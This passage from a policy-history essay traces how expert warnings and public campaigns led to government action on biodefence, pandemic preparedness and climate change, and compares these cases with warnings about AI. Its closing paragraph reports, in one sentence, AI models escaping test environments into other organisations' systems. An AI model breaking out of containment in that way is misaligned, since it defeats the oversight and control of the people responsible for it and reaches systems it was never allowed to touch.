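On 10 April Clinton and his Cabinet met seven outside experts, including Venter, Young and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had been warning about germ weapons for years. Clinton asked whether the fears were plausible, and the experts assured him they were. Young then suggested asking for about $100 million a year. Lederberg wanted at least five times as much, and the group proposed almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

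Clinton announced a civilian stockpile on 22 May, along with a directive that made Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism. In June he asked Congress for another $294 million for defence against chemical and biological weapons (White House, 1998). Congress approved most of it. In October he released $139 million of emergency money to the Department of Health and Human Services, including $127 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to start the stockpile and improve disease surveillance (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1998).

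By Wright's count, the health department's budget for bioterrorism rose nearly elevenfold, from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999. For 2000 the White House proposed $235 million and Congress provided $278 million. Clinton spoke of a 39% increase, probably because he was counting all departments, some of which already spent heavily on chemical and biological defence. The health department's $278 million was still well under the roughly $400 million a year that the experts had wanted.

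### What the scientists contributed

The timing supports the claim that the meeting mattered. Within six weeks Clinton had adopted the stockpile, research on new vaccines and a role for the Human Genome Project, all of which the experts had recommended. But the panel seems to have given him authority for a view he already held. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, thought the president had already made up his mind. USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998) reports that the press secretary said on the day of the meeting that Clinton had wanted a thorough briefing. In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), Clinton thanked Lederberg for giving him "experts to cite for my concern", so that nobody thought he was just reading too many novels late at night.

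Spending on counterterrorism would very likely have risen without Lederberg. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton mentioned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the old Soviet weapons programmes before the novel. Two Pentagon panels had called for stronger defences in late 1997. In August 1998, two months before Congress passed the budget, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa and killed 224 people. But Lederberg's group probably directed more of the money to civilian medicine, which had received very little.

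Biodefence received plenty of publicity, much of it from officials, though there was no mass campaign for it. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. Wright calls this a wild overestimate. The American Society for Microbiology, with about 42,000 members, pressed the Senate for money, and in January 1999 the White House ran its own media campaign for the next budget.

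Critics had serious objections to the policy. Specialists such as Brian Jenkins of RAND pointed out that terrorists had shown only modest interest in germs, which are hard to produce and spread in quantity. Congress's auditors found that agencies had not based their funding on a sound assessment of the threat. Paul Pillar of the CIA thought that the emphasis on extreme weapons took money from defences against ordinary bombs. None of these sceptics was among the seven experts, because Clarke had asked Lederberg, Young and Venter to help choose the panel. Some members also had a financial interest. Venter pressed for federal support for gene sequencing, his own field, and another expert's company wanted a contract to make smallpox vaccine. Clinton could easily have overestimated how much independent support the policy had from the panel's agreement.

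The publicity may even have done harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Supporters of the programme could point to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Clinton told his interviewers he would be delighted if critics could say in 20 years that "Clinton was a kook; nothing happened". That is a fair answer, but if nothing happened, it would be hard to tell whether the defence had worked or the alarm had been false.

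### Bush and *The Great Influenza*

In August 2005 Bush took John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, on holiday to his ranch in Texas. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, remembers him giving her the book on his return and saying, "We need a national strategy." Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, which draws on an interview with her, describes an advance copy of a new book, although it had been on sale since early 2004. The error matters little because Bush himself said in October 2005 that the book had heightened his concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*. Nobody has found comparable evidence for Musk's meeting with Obama, though Barry's book was on public sale and so was not a private warning.

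On 1 November Bush announced a national strategy and requested $7.1 billion in emergency funding, mainly to develop vaccines and stockpile drugs. Barry testified the next day at a Senate hearing, *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2005). Congress granted about $3.8 billion in December and another $2.3 billion in June 2006, 86% of the request in total. The December law also protected makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from most lawsuits, as Bush had sought.

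A year later Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Clinton had said in 1999 that there was no market for such products and that the government would have to pay.

Bird flu is the main rival explanation. The H5N1 strain had killed about 60 people in Asia since 1997, and scientists saw signs that it might be changing to spread easily between humans. Another is Hurricane Katrina, which struck on 29 August. The government's slow response badly damaged Bush, and Time described him recommending Barry's book at a September news conference while under attack over the hurricane. The Week's *Avian Flu* quoted two newspaper editorials from that autumn. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the book had "jolted him into action", while the Los Angeles Times reported that critics detected "a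 whiff of desperation".

The best evidence against giving the book too much credit is that the Senate voted on 29 September, a month before Bush's request, to add $3.9 billion for flu preparations to a defence bill. Senators had read about bird flu and watched the response to Katrina, and many wanted to show that the president was unprepared. Congress would therefore probably have spent billions even if Bush had not read the book. His reading helps to explain why he took a personal interest and wanted a strategy for the whole government. Newspapers and health experts kept the subject in public view that autumn, but no large campaign was demanding action.

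### Warnings to Trump before COVID-19

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of global health, met Donald Trump in December 2016 and urged him to prepare for a pandemic. Business Insider, summarizing an interview in The Wall Street Journal, reported that he had given other presidential candidates the same advice. He had also made the argument publicly in a 2015 TED talk. "I wish I had done more to call attention to the danger," he said in May 2020, according to Fox News. Like Musk's story about Obama, this account comes from the man who gave the warning, but the talk shows that he held the view at the time.

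In 2018 Gates tried a more specific approach, asking Trump whether he would like to be the president who got a universal flu vaccine started, one that protects against many strains. According to Gates, Trump was "super interested" and called the head of the Food and Drug Administration on speakerphone. Quartz reported that Gates knew this would not be enough. He thought somebody had to go back to Trump with a concrete plan that fitted the available resources, and that it was up to him and others who cared about the subject to talk to federal officials.

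In September 2019 Trump signed *Executive Order 13887* (White House, 2019), which created a task force to plan faster flu vaccine manufacturing and vaccines against many or all flu viruses. But much of what the order required of agencies was studies and cost estimates, and it provided no extra money (Schumaker, *President Trump issues executive order to improve flu vaccine*, 2019). The task force had 120 days to report, so its plan was due on 17 January 2020, a few days before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19.

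The order resembles what Gates had asked for, but Tim Morrison, who led biodefence work at the National Security Council, wrote in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020) that his own staff had drafted it. The unusually deadly flu season of 2017–18 could also have prompted it. The resemblance is therefore only weak evidence that Gates influenced the order.

Trump's team had received another warning a week before he took office. On 13 January 2017 Obama's officials led at least 30 of its members through an exercise that lasted about three hours and covered an invented flu pandemic, a hurricane, a cyberattack and a terrorist attack. Politico's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020) reconstructed the session from documents and more than a dozen interviews. Obama's officials warned of shortages of ventilators and antiviral drugs and said that a unified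 national response was "paramount". A law required such an exercise, but Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, chose to include a pandemic.

About two-thirds of the Trump representatives who attended the pandemic exercise had left the administration by March 2020. A former official could not say whether Trump had ever heard about the exercise, and said the president spent little time on things that might happen. None of Politico's sources argued that the meeting could have dramatically changed events three years later. The exercise scores 0 on the scale of effects, even though the people giving the warning spent hours with most of the incoming Cabinet.

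### The closed White House directorate

In May 2018 the White House closed the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefence, which Obama had created in 2014. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* notes that the directorate's staff moved to other units. In 2020, former Obama officials cited the closure as proof that Trump had ignored their warnings. Morrison, who took over the merged directorate, replied that the White House had combined three overlapping units into a stronger one.

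CSIS blamed the closure of the White House pandemic office partly on fading memories of the 2014 Ebola outbreak and partly on the ambitions of John Bolton, the new national security adviser. Obama had also closed a White House health office, in 2009, and opened the pandemic office only after Ebola, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*. Presidents of both parties seem to have been more willing to go without such an office when no outbreak was in the news. The closure's effect on the response to COVID-19 is uncertain, because much of the staff kept working on the same subject.

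### Navarro's memos

Axios obtained two memos in which Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, warned about COVID-19 (*Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January*, 2020). In the first, sent to the National Security Council on 29 January 2020, he called for an immediate ban on travel from China. He estimated that the ban would cost $34.6 billion over a year, while doing nothing could cost up to $5.7 trillion and lead to as many as 543,000 American deaths. In the second, sent to the president on 23 February, he wrote that as many as one to two million Americans could die. He asked for at least $3 billion and listed supplies the country would need, including a billion face masks.

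Trump's restrictions on travel from China took effect on 2 February, four days after the first memo. By then, health officials had also recommended restrictions, and airlines were cancelling flights. Trump later said he had not seen the memos but had done "more or less" what Navarro suggested (Axios, 2020). On 24 February, the day after the second memo, the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion. Officials could hardly have prepared that request in a day, so Navarro was probably trying to influence a decision already under way. Congress approved $8.3 billion in early March.

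Navarro's colleagues doubted his motives. One official who received the memos told Axios that the first looked like an alarmist attempt to draw attention to Navarro's "anti-China agenda", and that the second gave no basis for its projections. They had reason to be wary, since Navarro had long wanted tougher policies on China and might have proposed a travel ban on much weaker evidence. But he was broadly right about the danger, and COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans by May 2022. His motives were a reason to check his figures, which the government's epidemiologists could do. Officials who doubted Altman's claims about AGI had no comparable experts to ask.

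Navarro worked in the White House but apparently struggled to reach the president. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told Axios that Navarro wrote the memos because there was a "total blockage" on getting the facts to Trump.

### The $65 billion plan of 2021

In September 2021 the Biden White House published a plan to prepare for future pandemics. It would have cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years, with vaccines as the largest item. COVID-19 had killed roughly 650,000 Americans by then, so the danger was already obvious. The administration asked Congress to start with at least $15 billion in a large spending bill. The House passed the bill with much less for preparedness, and the Senate never passed it. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 contained no money for the plan. Biden also requested $88 billion over five years in his 2023 budget, but Congress did not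 approve it.

This plan had the most organised outside support of any of the pandemic cases. Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by Gabe Bankman-Fried with money from his brother Sam, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had lobbied Congress for $30 billion since early 2021 and paid for advertising. It never became a mass movement, and few voters are likely to have heard of it. Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Congress had turned down most of the money before the collapse, so the scandal does not explain the failure.

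In December 2022 Congress passed a law creating a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. The office cost very little compared with the original plan, and the second Trump administration left it almost without staff in 2025.

Congress provided $6.1 billion after bird flu had killed 60 people in Asia, but almost none of the $65 billion requested after COVID-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of people in the United States. The size of the later request explains part of the difference. Congress had also spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19 relief, so some legislators felt they had already paid. The plan was also competing with child care and climate measures for room in a single bill that only Democrats supported. Preparedness no longer had the broad support of 2005, because the parties had fought for a year and a half over masks, closures and vaccines.

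### Levels of effect and performance in 2020

The levels in the table describe what the government did after each warning, whether or not the warning caused it.

| Warning | Government action | Level | Evidence that the warning contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederberg and other experts, 1998 | Civilian stockpile and biodefence money | 3 | Strong for the form of the spending, weaker for the total |
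| Barry's book, 2005 | $6.1 billion for flu preparations | 3 | Bush's own statement, though the Senate had moved first |
| Gates, 2016–18 | Task force on flu vaccines, without new money | 3, only for the new body | Weak |
| Transition exercise, 2017 | None known | 0 | None |
| Navarro's first memo, 2020 | Travel restrictions | 4 | Weak, since Trump denies having seen it |
| Navarro's second memo, 2020 | Emergency funding | 3 | Weak |

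The liability law of December 2005 would count as level 4, but it freed companies from a legal risk rather than placing a duty on them. Companies accept that kind of rule more easily than the kind Musk wanted for AI.

Money for preparedness did not ensure a good response to COVID-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of preparedness, ranked the United States first of 195 countries. By the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed about 350,000 Americans. In February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty tests, which delayed testing by weeks. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government had distributed tens of millions of masks from the stockpile that Clinton started, and it had not replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country might need in a year.

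The earlier spending did more for vaccines. BARDA helped to pay for several of the COVID-19 vaccines, and Americans outside trials received their first doses in December 2020. Bush's 2005 request also included $2.8 billion for producing flu vaccines in cell cultures, which is faster than growing them in chicken eggs, but in his 2019 order Trump complained that manufacturers still made most flu vaccines in eggs, using a 70-year-old process.

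### Why some warnings produced spending

The two clearest successes had five things in common, and before 2020 the AI warnings had few of them.

| Condition | Clinton, 1998 | Bush, 2005 | AI before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid account | *The Cobra Event* | *The Great Influenza* | Bostrom's book, and films that made the subject easy to mock |
| An existing agency | The health department and CDC | The same | None with responsibility for advanced AI |
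| A remedy that money can buy | Medicines and vaccines | Vaccines and antiviral drugs | Research, with no agreed solution |
| A recent scare | Tokyo and the embassy bombings | Bird flu and Katrina | None |
| No organised opponent | Only individual sceptics | None of note | None against research, but companies would probably have fought regulation |

Two successes are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, since any two successes will have something in common. Comparing them with the warnings that brought little or no new money helps a little. Gates offered Trump a remedy that existing agencies could have bought, but Ebola had faded from memory and Trump was not much interested in distant dangers. The 2021 plan came after the worst scare in a century, but its supporters still could not get it through a divided Congress. A president's own curiosity may also matter, since Clinton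 and Bush both recommended to other people the books they had read. That would fit the finding by Meyer and his co-authors that it matters what policy-makers are already inclined to believe.

The remedy seems to have been especially important, because Clinton and Bush could ask for a sum of money and the CDC or the health department could spend it on known products. Much of the spending would be useful even if the feared event never happened. Lederberg argued in 1998 that better disease surveillance would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks, and the American Society for Microbiology told senators that none of the new capacity would be wasted.

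White House officials used nearly the same reasoning about AI in 2016, when they said that the best policies were almost the same whether or not superintelligence was a danger. Lederberg used the argument to justify a large new programme, whereas the officials used it to explain why the warning should change policy very little. This was probably because the government could buy antibiotics to stockpile in 1998 but could not buy a method for controlling a superintelligence in 2016.

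Before 2020, a government could have paid people to study and test AI systems, as Britain did in 2023, though they would have had much less to test.

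## Private warnings and public campaigns on climate change

American presidents received written warnings about climate change from 1965, more than 20 years before the subject became a public cause. They mostly responded by funding research. Britain passed a binding law in 2008, after scientists, party leaders and a large campaign had asked for tougher action. Climate change has the longest record of both private warnings and public campaigns, and archives have released many of the memos.

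### Early memos to Johnson and Nixon

In January 1965 Donald Hornig, Lyndon Johnson's science adviser, told the president in a memo that a panel was considering the effects of carbon dioxide on climate, according to DeSmog's *Revealed* (2024). The President's Science Advisory Committee published the resulting report, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, in 1965. In an appendix, five scientists led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote that humanity was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment" by burning coal, oil and gas. They expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by nearly 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly.

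They asked for decades of careful measurement. They also wanted the government to explore ways of cooling the planet, such as spreading tiny reflective particles over the oceans, which they thought might cost about $500 million a year. Their conclusions did not include burning less fuel. Johnson published the report and asked departments to consider its recommendations, but his covering letter dealt with pollution in general and did not mention carbon dioxide. The warning reached level 2 on the scale of effects.

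Four years later Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to Richard Nixon, raised the issue again in a memo to Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman. Moynihan (1969) wrote that the expected rise in carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 7°F and raise the sea by 10 feet. "Goodbye New York," he added. "Goodbye Washington, for that matter." His temperature figure was the top of the range in the 1965 report, which started at about 1°F. By 2000 the world had warmed by a little over 1°F. He proposed only that the administration get involved, perhaps through NATO, and begin with a worldwide monitoring system.

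Heffner (1970), the deputy head of the White House science office, replied four months later. He described two groups of "doom-sayers", one predicting an ice age and the other a flood. He agreed that it was important to find out the truth, asked the head of the weather agency to give the problem some attention, and planned to mention it in a speech to engineers, which is a level 1 response.

In December 1971 the same office drew up a plan for 16 monitoring stations, with spending to peak at $23 million in 1974. Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* reported that the government never carried it out and that archivists could not find out why. The government did open three more carbon dioxide stations in 1973, but no surviving document connects them to Moynihan's memo.

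### Frank Press's memo to Carter

The most direct warning to a president was a one-page memo of 7 July 1977 to Jimmy Carter from his science adviser, the geophysicist Frank Press, titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977). Press told Carter that carbon dioxide might reach one and a half to two times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5°C to 5°C. He explained that the problem was urgent because countries could not switch fuels quickly, and that by the time the effects became obvious, some years after 2000, it might be too late for new energy sources to help.

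A stamp on the memo confirms that Carter saw it, according to a Guardian article republished by Portside. No such evidence exists for any of the private warnings about AI before 2020. But Press asked for little. He wrote that existing knowledge "does not justify emergency action" to limit fossil fuels, and recommended that long-term energy plans account for the danger, with more nuclear power and more research on renewables.

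James Schlesinger, who became Carter's energy secretary that August, advised him to do even less. In a note attached to the memo, he wrote that the policy implications were still too uncertain for the president to get involved. The White House officials who wrote about superintelligence in 2016 reached a similar conclusion.

Congress set up a national climate programme in September 1978, which is level 3, but the memo probably did not cause it. Press told Carter that he was already working on such a programme with other agencies. The Department of Energy also traced its own carbon dioxide research to a workshop in Miami Beach in March 1977, four months before the memo, where scientists agreed that existing work was far too slow. Carter's approval may have helped, but officials had already begun the work.

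### The Charney report and synthetic fuels

In 1979 Press asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the predictions were. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The best estimate is still 3°C.

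The panel also explained why temperature records would show the warming late. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds roughly the same amount of warming, about 3°C, so the eventual warming in degrees is about 3 × log₂(C/C₀), where C is the present concentration and C₀ the original one. The panel put C at 334 parts per million and C₀ at probably about 290. The formula gives 0.6°C, but by 1979 thermometers had recorded only about half of that, because the oceans were still absorbing heat. An official who waited for clear evidence of warming would therefore always be seeing the effect of an earlier, lower concentration. In the foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

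This was a good answer to Schlesinger, but Carter's more immediate worry was oil. The revolution in Iran had pushed up its price, and Americans were queuing for petrol. On 15 July, eight days before Charney's panel met, Carter proposed a huge programme of synthetic fuels, much of it liquid fuel made from coal. According to the history site All Our Yesterdays, he wanted to protect the country from jumps in the oil price. Making and burning liquid fuel from coal releases considerably more carbon dioxide than making and burning ordinary petrol.

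Carter signed the programme into law in June 1980, with about $20 billion in initial funding. The same law ordered another study of carbon dioxide, so Congress paid for both the fuel and research into the harm it might do. Congress closed the programme a few years later, after oil became cheap again.

The scientists had not asked Carter to stop. *The Origins and Making of Changing Climate*, a history of that later study, reports that experts at the time often expressed deep concern but did not recommend major policy changes, because of the uncertainties and the lack of good alternatives. According to All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, Press himself tried in April 1980 to restrain Gus Speth, the head of the White House environment council, who was warning more loudly.

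Even climate research was easy to cut. Papers held by the American Institute of Physics describe how the federal government suddenly closed its main programme on the effects of carbon dioxide in mid-1981, a few months after Ronald Reagan took office, though the energy department kept funding some of the work.

### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

The oil company Exxon was getting similar warnings from its own staff. Edward David, who had authorised the 1971 monitoring plan at the White House, ran Exxon's research company from 1977 to 1986 and approved a project that used an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide. In December 1980 the Exxon scientist Henry Shaw sent a colleague a report that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by 1.5°C to 3°C, according to Climate Files. An internal industry memo, apparently also from Exxon, is in the record of a hearing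 by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Its author called the potential problem "great and urgent" but thought too little was known to justify a major change in energy use, which was nearly the same advice Press had given Carter.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's scientists had been. The 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications it reviewed contained 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these with their own models, often together with academics, and took the other four from outside work.

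The researchers first compared the predicted rate of warming with the actual rate, and 10 of the 16 projections agreed within the margin of error. A projection with correct physics can still fail this test if its author misjudged how much fuel people would burn, so they also compared the warming per unit of extra heating from greenhouse gases. On that test, 12 of the 16 agreed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test and on whether the researchers counted related projections separately. The average prediction was 0.20°C of warming per decade.

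They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming. For example, if the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist predicted 0.25°C, the error is 0.05°C. A forecast of no warming would have been wrong by 0.20°C, four times as much, so the scientist's projection scores 75%. The company's models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

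These results warrant some caution because a projection with wide error bars passes the first test more easily, and two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. ExxonMobil replied that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, according to the University of Notre Dame's copy of *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. That is largely true, and Supran and colleagues themselves found that the company's projections matched those of academics and governments. Five of the 12 documents they used for the test were publicly available scientific papers.

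Officials therefore had the science, but they did not know that the company privately considered it sound. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although his scientists had been making good ones for nearly 20 years. A sceptical senator would have found the danger harder to dismiss if an oil company had confirmed it in 1982.

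The warnings to Exxon and to Carter both led first to more research. Exxon's managers could then end a project and contradict the warnings in public. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, could also ignore the Charney report, but because the National Academy of Sciences had published it, other scientists could build on it and quote it to the next government.

### Crispin Tickell and Margaret Thatcher

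Crispin Tickell, a British diplomat who had written a book on climate in the 1970s, is the best example from climate history in favor of private access. On a flight home from Paris in May 1984, Margaret Thatcher asked her officials for new ideas for a summit of the large democracies. Tickell suggested climate change, according to Darwall (2013). On 27 September 1988, she devoted part of a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, to the danger of climate change.

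DeSmog's *How Margaret Thatcher Came to Sound the Climate Alarm* (2014) credits Tickell with persuading Thatcher and drafting much of the speech, but the government files suggest he played a smaller part. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* names George Guise, an adviser in Downing Street, as the speechwriter. It also describes Thatcher as looking for new issues and, as a trained chemist, able to understand this one. Tickell probably introduced her to the subject, but other people could have done so by 1988.

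Thatcher's *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* gives little support to the theory, preferred by her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, that she used climate as an excuse to close coal mines. The speech does not contain the word "coal", and she had defeated the miners' strike three years earlier. She told the scientists that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment" with the planet. The phrase is very close to Revelle's of 1965, which suggests that the American scientists' argument had reached her by some route, though many people had repeated it by then.

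The second draft of Thatcher's speech included a worldwide levy on fuel. Lawson called the ideas "bizarre" and "political dynamite", and Downing Street took the levy out. The final speech called for more research and made a general commitment to sustainable development. Television crews did not cover the speech, and Thatcher had to read it by candlelight because her staff had expected the crews to bring lights.

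Tickell, by then ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Thatcher's private secretary that the next thing was to "make sure that something happens" (Tickell, in *Environmental Affairs*). Thatcher held a climate seminar in Downing Street in 1989, called for an international agreement at the UN that November, and in May 1990 opened the Hadley Centre, which still runs Britain's main climate models. In her speech that day, she welcomed the first report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as "an authoritative early warning system" (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). She also offered to bring British emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share. The offer did not become law, so her actions reach level 3.

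### Hansen's testimony in 1988

Three months before Thatcher's speech, Hansen had told a US Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural variation. He spoke on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, when the temperature in Washington came close to 100°F. Newspapers put the story on their front pages.

Hansen had said much the same to senators in November 1987 and attracted little notice. He had also supplied unpublished results to Charney's panel in 1979. His argument had hardly changed, but the weather had, which fits Kingdon's account of a policy window well. Hansen testified as a government scientist at an open hearing, with no organised campaign behind him, though campaigners used his words for years afterwards.

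In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, then a candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed a 1990 law that established a permanent federal climate research programme, and in 1992 he signed a UN climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2009 the House passed a national cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Hansen's testimony made climate change widely known and probably helped to secure funding for research (level 3). Campaigners and scientists then tried for two decades to get a cap through Congress, but failed against organised opposition from energy companies.

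### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Britain did pass a binding climate law. In 2005 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, began the Big Ask, a campaign for a law requiring governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% every year. Supporters wrote to and visited their members of Parliament, and 412 of the 646 signed a motion in favour. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to show that his party had changed and backed a bill in September 2006. The Labour government announced its own bill that November.

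The Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The Act requires the government to keep emissions within five-year limits called carbon budgets and to meet a target for 2050. It binds ministers rather than companies. Judges can enforce it, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

Experts supplied most of the numbers in the Act. The first draft aimed for a 60% cut in emissions by 2050, as the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, had recommended in 2000. In October 2008 the new Committee on Climate Change, which the Act made permanent, advised that 60% was too low, and ministers raised the target to 80% within two weeks. Parliament adopted five-year carbon budgets instead of the yearly cuts that campaigners had wanted.

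Besides publicising the issue, the campaigners published a draft bill in 2005, when the government was relying on voluntary targets that it was likely to miss. One of their staff, Bryony Worthington, then worked with the civil servants who wrote the government's bill. She had this access because a public campaign had made ministers want a law.

### The protests and the net zero law

In 2019 Britain replaced the 80% target with net zero, which requires the country to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The law changed after months of protest, but the dates suggest that the protesters played a smaller role than they might appear to have.

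| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2018 | The IPCC reports on how to limit warming to 1.5°C |
| 15 October 2018 | The government asks its climate committee when Britain should reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | The protest group Extinction Rebellion launches in London |
| 15 February 2019 | Pupils hold the first large school strike across Britain |
| 15–25 April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion blocks roads in London, and police arrest more than 1,000 people |
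| 1 May 2019 | The Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

The government asked for the advice before either movement had begun in Britain, so British protests cannot have caused the request. A minister had also told Parliament in 2016 that net zero would become law at some point. Extinction Rebellion demanded net zero by 2025, but the government chose the committee's date of 2050.

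The protests may still have affected how quickly ministers accepted the advice. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that net zero could cost more than £1 trillion. In 1988 Lawson's objection had been enough to remove one sentence from a speech, but in 2019 the prime minister, Theresa May, overruled Hammond. Her official advisers had published an estimate that the cost in 2050 would be 1–2% of national income, no more than Parliament had accepted for the old target. She was also about to leave office and wanted an achievement, and after that spring few MPs wanted to oppose her. The Commons approved the change without a vote.

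Barrie, Fleming and Rowan looked for a direct effect of the school strikes on politicians. They collected about 2.4 million Twitter posts and 150,000 parliamentary speeches by 553 MPs between June 2017 and December 2019, and identified those that mentioned climate. They matched each MP, day by day, with the strikes in that MP's constituency. They compared each MP with their usual behaviour and controlled for events that affected all MPs at the same time, such as a visit by the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg.

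On the day of a local strike, an MP posted about 0.21 more messages about climate than expected, or roughly one extra message for every five strikes. The effect faded within days and was larger for Labour MPs than for Conservatives, who were in government. The strikes had no measurable effect on what MPs said in Parliament, even when the researchers allowed a week for a response or counted only the next sitting day.

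This is good evidence that a local strike by itself changed very little, but weaker evidence about the effect of the movement as a whole. MPs posted about climate nearly six times as often in 2019 as in the previous two years, and mentioned it in Parliament more than three times as often. If the strikes influenced every MP through the national news, the method would not have detected that influence, because it removes anything that affected all MPs.

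Other research attributes more influence to protest. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that school strikes raised support for Green parties in the 2019 European elections, which would give other parties a reason to respond. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites an American study by Jon Agnone, who found that protest and public opinion together changed environmental law more than either could alone. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the finding fits Britain in 2019, where most voters and all the main parties already supported action.

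### Whether campaigns or experts made the rules

One common view is that public campaigns were decisive, because governments had heard the private warnings for decades and made no binding commitments until the public demanded them. A rival view is that expert bodies wrote the rules and campaigns only affected when governments adopted them.

| Warning or campaign | Government action | Level | Evidence that it contributed |
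|---|---|---|---|
| Science advisers, 1965 | An official report on the danger | 2 | Strong, since they wrote it |
| Moynihan, 1969 | A reply | 1 | Strong |
| Press, 1977 | US climate research programme | 3 | Weak, since it had already begun |
| Tickell, 1984–90 | Thatcher's speeches and the Hadley Centre | 3 | Good for her interest, weaker for the centre |
| Hansen, 1988 | A permanent US research programme | 3 | Moderate |
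| The Big Ask, 2005–08 | Climate Change Act | 4 | Strong |
| Protests, 2018–19 | Net zero law | 4 | Weak for the decision, moderate for its speed |

The rival view is accurate about the targets. In both 2008 and 2019, ministers adopted the target an expert body recommended and rejected the one campaigners had asked for. The view is less accurate about the legal duty and the timing. The idea of a legal duty came largely from the Big Ask campaign, so campaigners influenced the content of the policy as well as its timing. An IPCC report and the government's own request also started the process behind the 2019 target before British protesters pressed for it.

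The private warnings led to measuring stations, climate models, the Charney estimate and a habit of asking scientists for advice. Without these, the Big Ask would have had no agreed target, and ministers would have had no credible way to judge the cost. But research cost little and few people opposed it, whereas a limit on emissions would have raised fuel prices for voters and threatened large companies. In 1977, Press could offer Carter few substitutes for coal and oil. By 2008, Britain had cheap gas, a growing wind industry and only a few thousand coal miners, so the law was easier to accept. The United States had much the same science and large campaigns too, but it had far more coal and oil to defend, and its Senate could block a bill the House had passed.

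### How AI differs from climate change

Britain passed a binding climate law 43 years after Revelle's appendix. Governments are unlikely to have that long with AI. The first cases of AI models getting out of test environments and into other organisations' systems came only 11 years after Musk's reported meeting with Obama. But officials can react faster to AI because its failures can appear within months of a model's release, whereas the ocean delays the warming caused by emissions.

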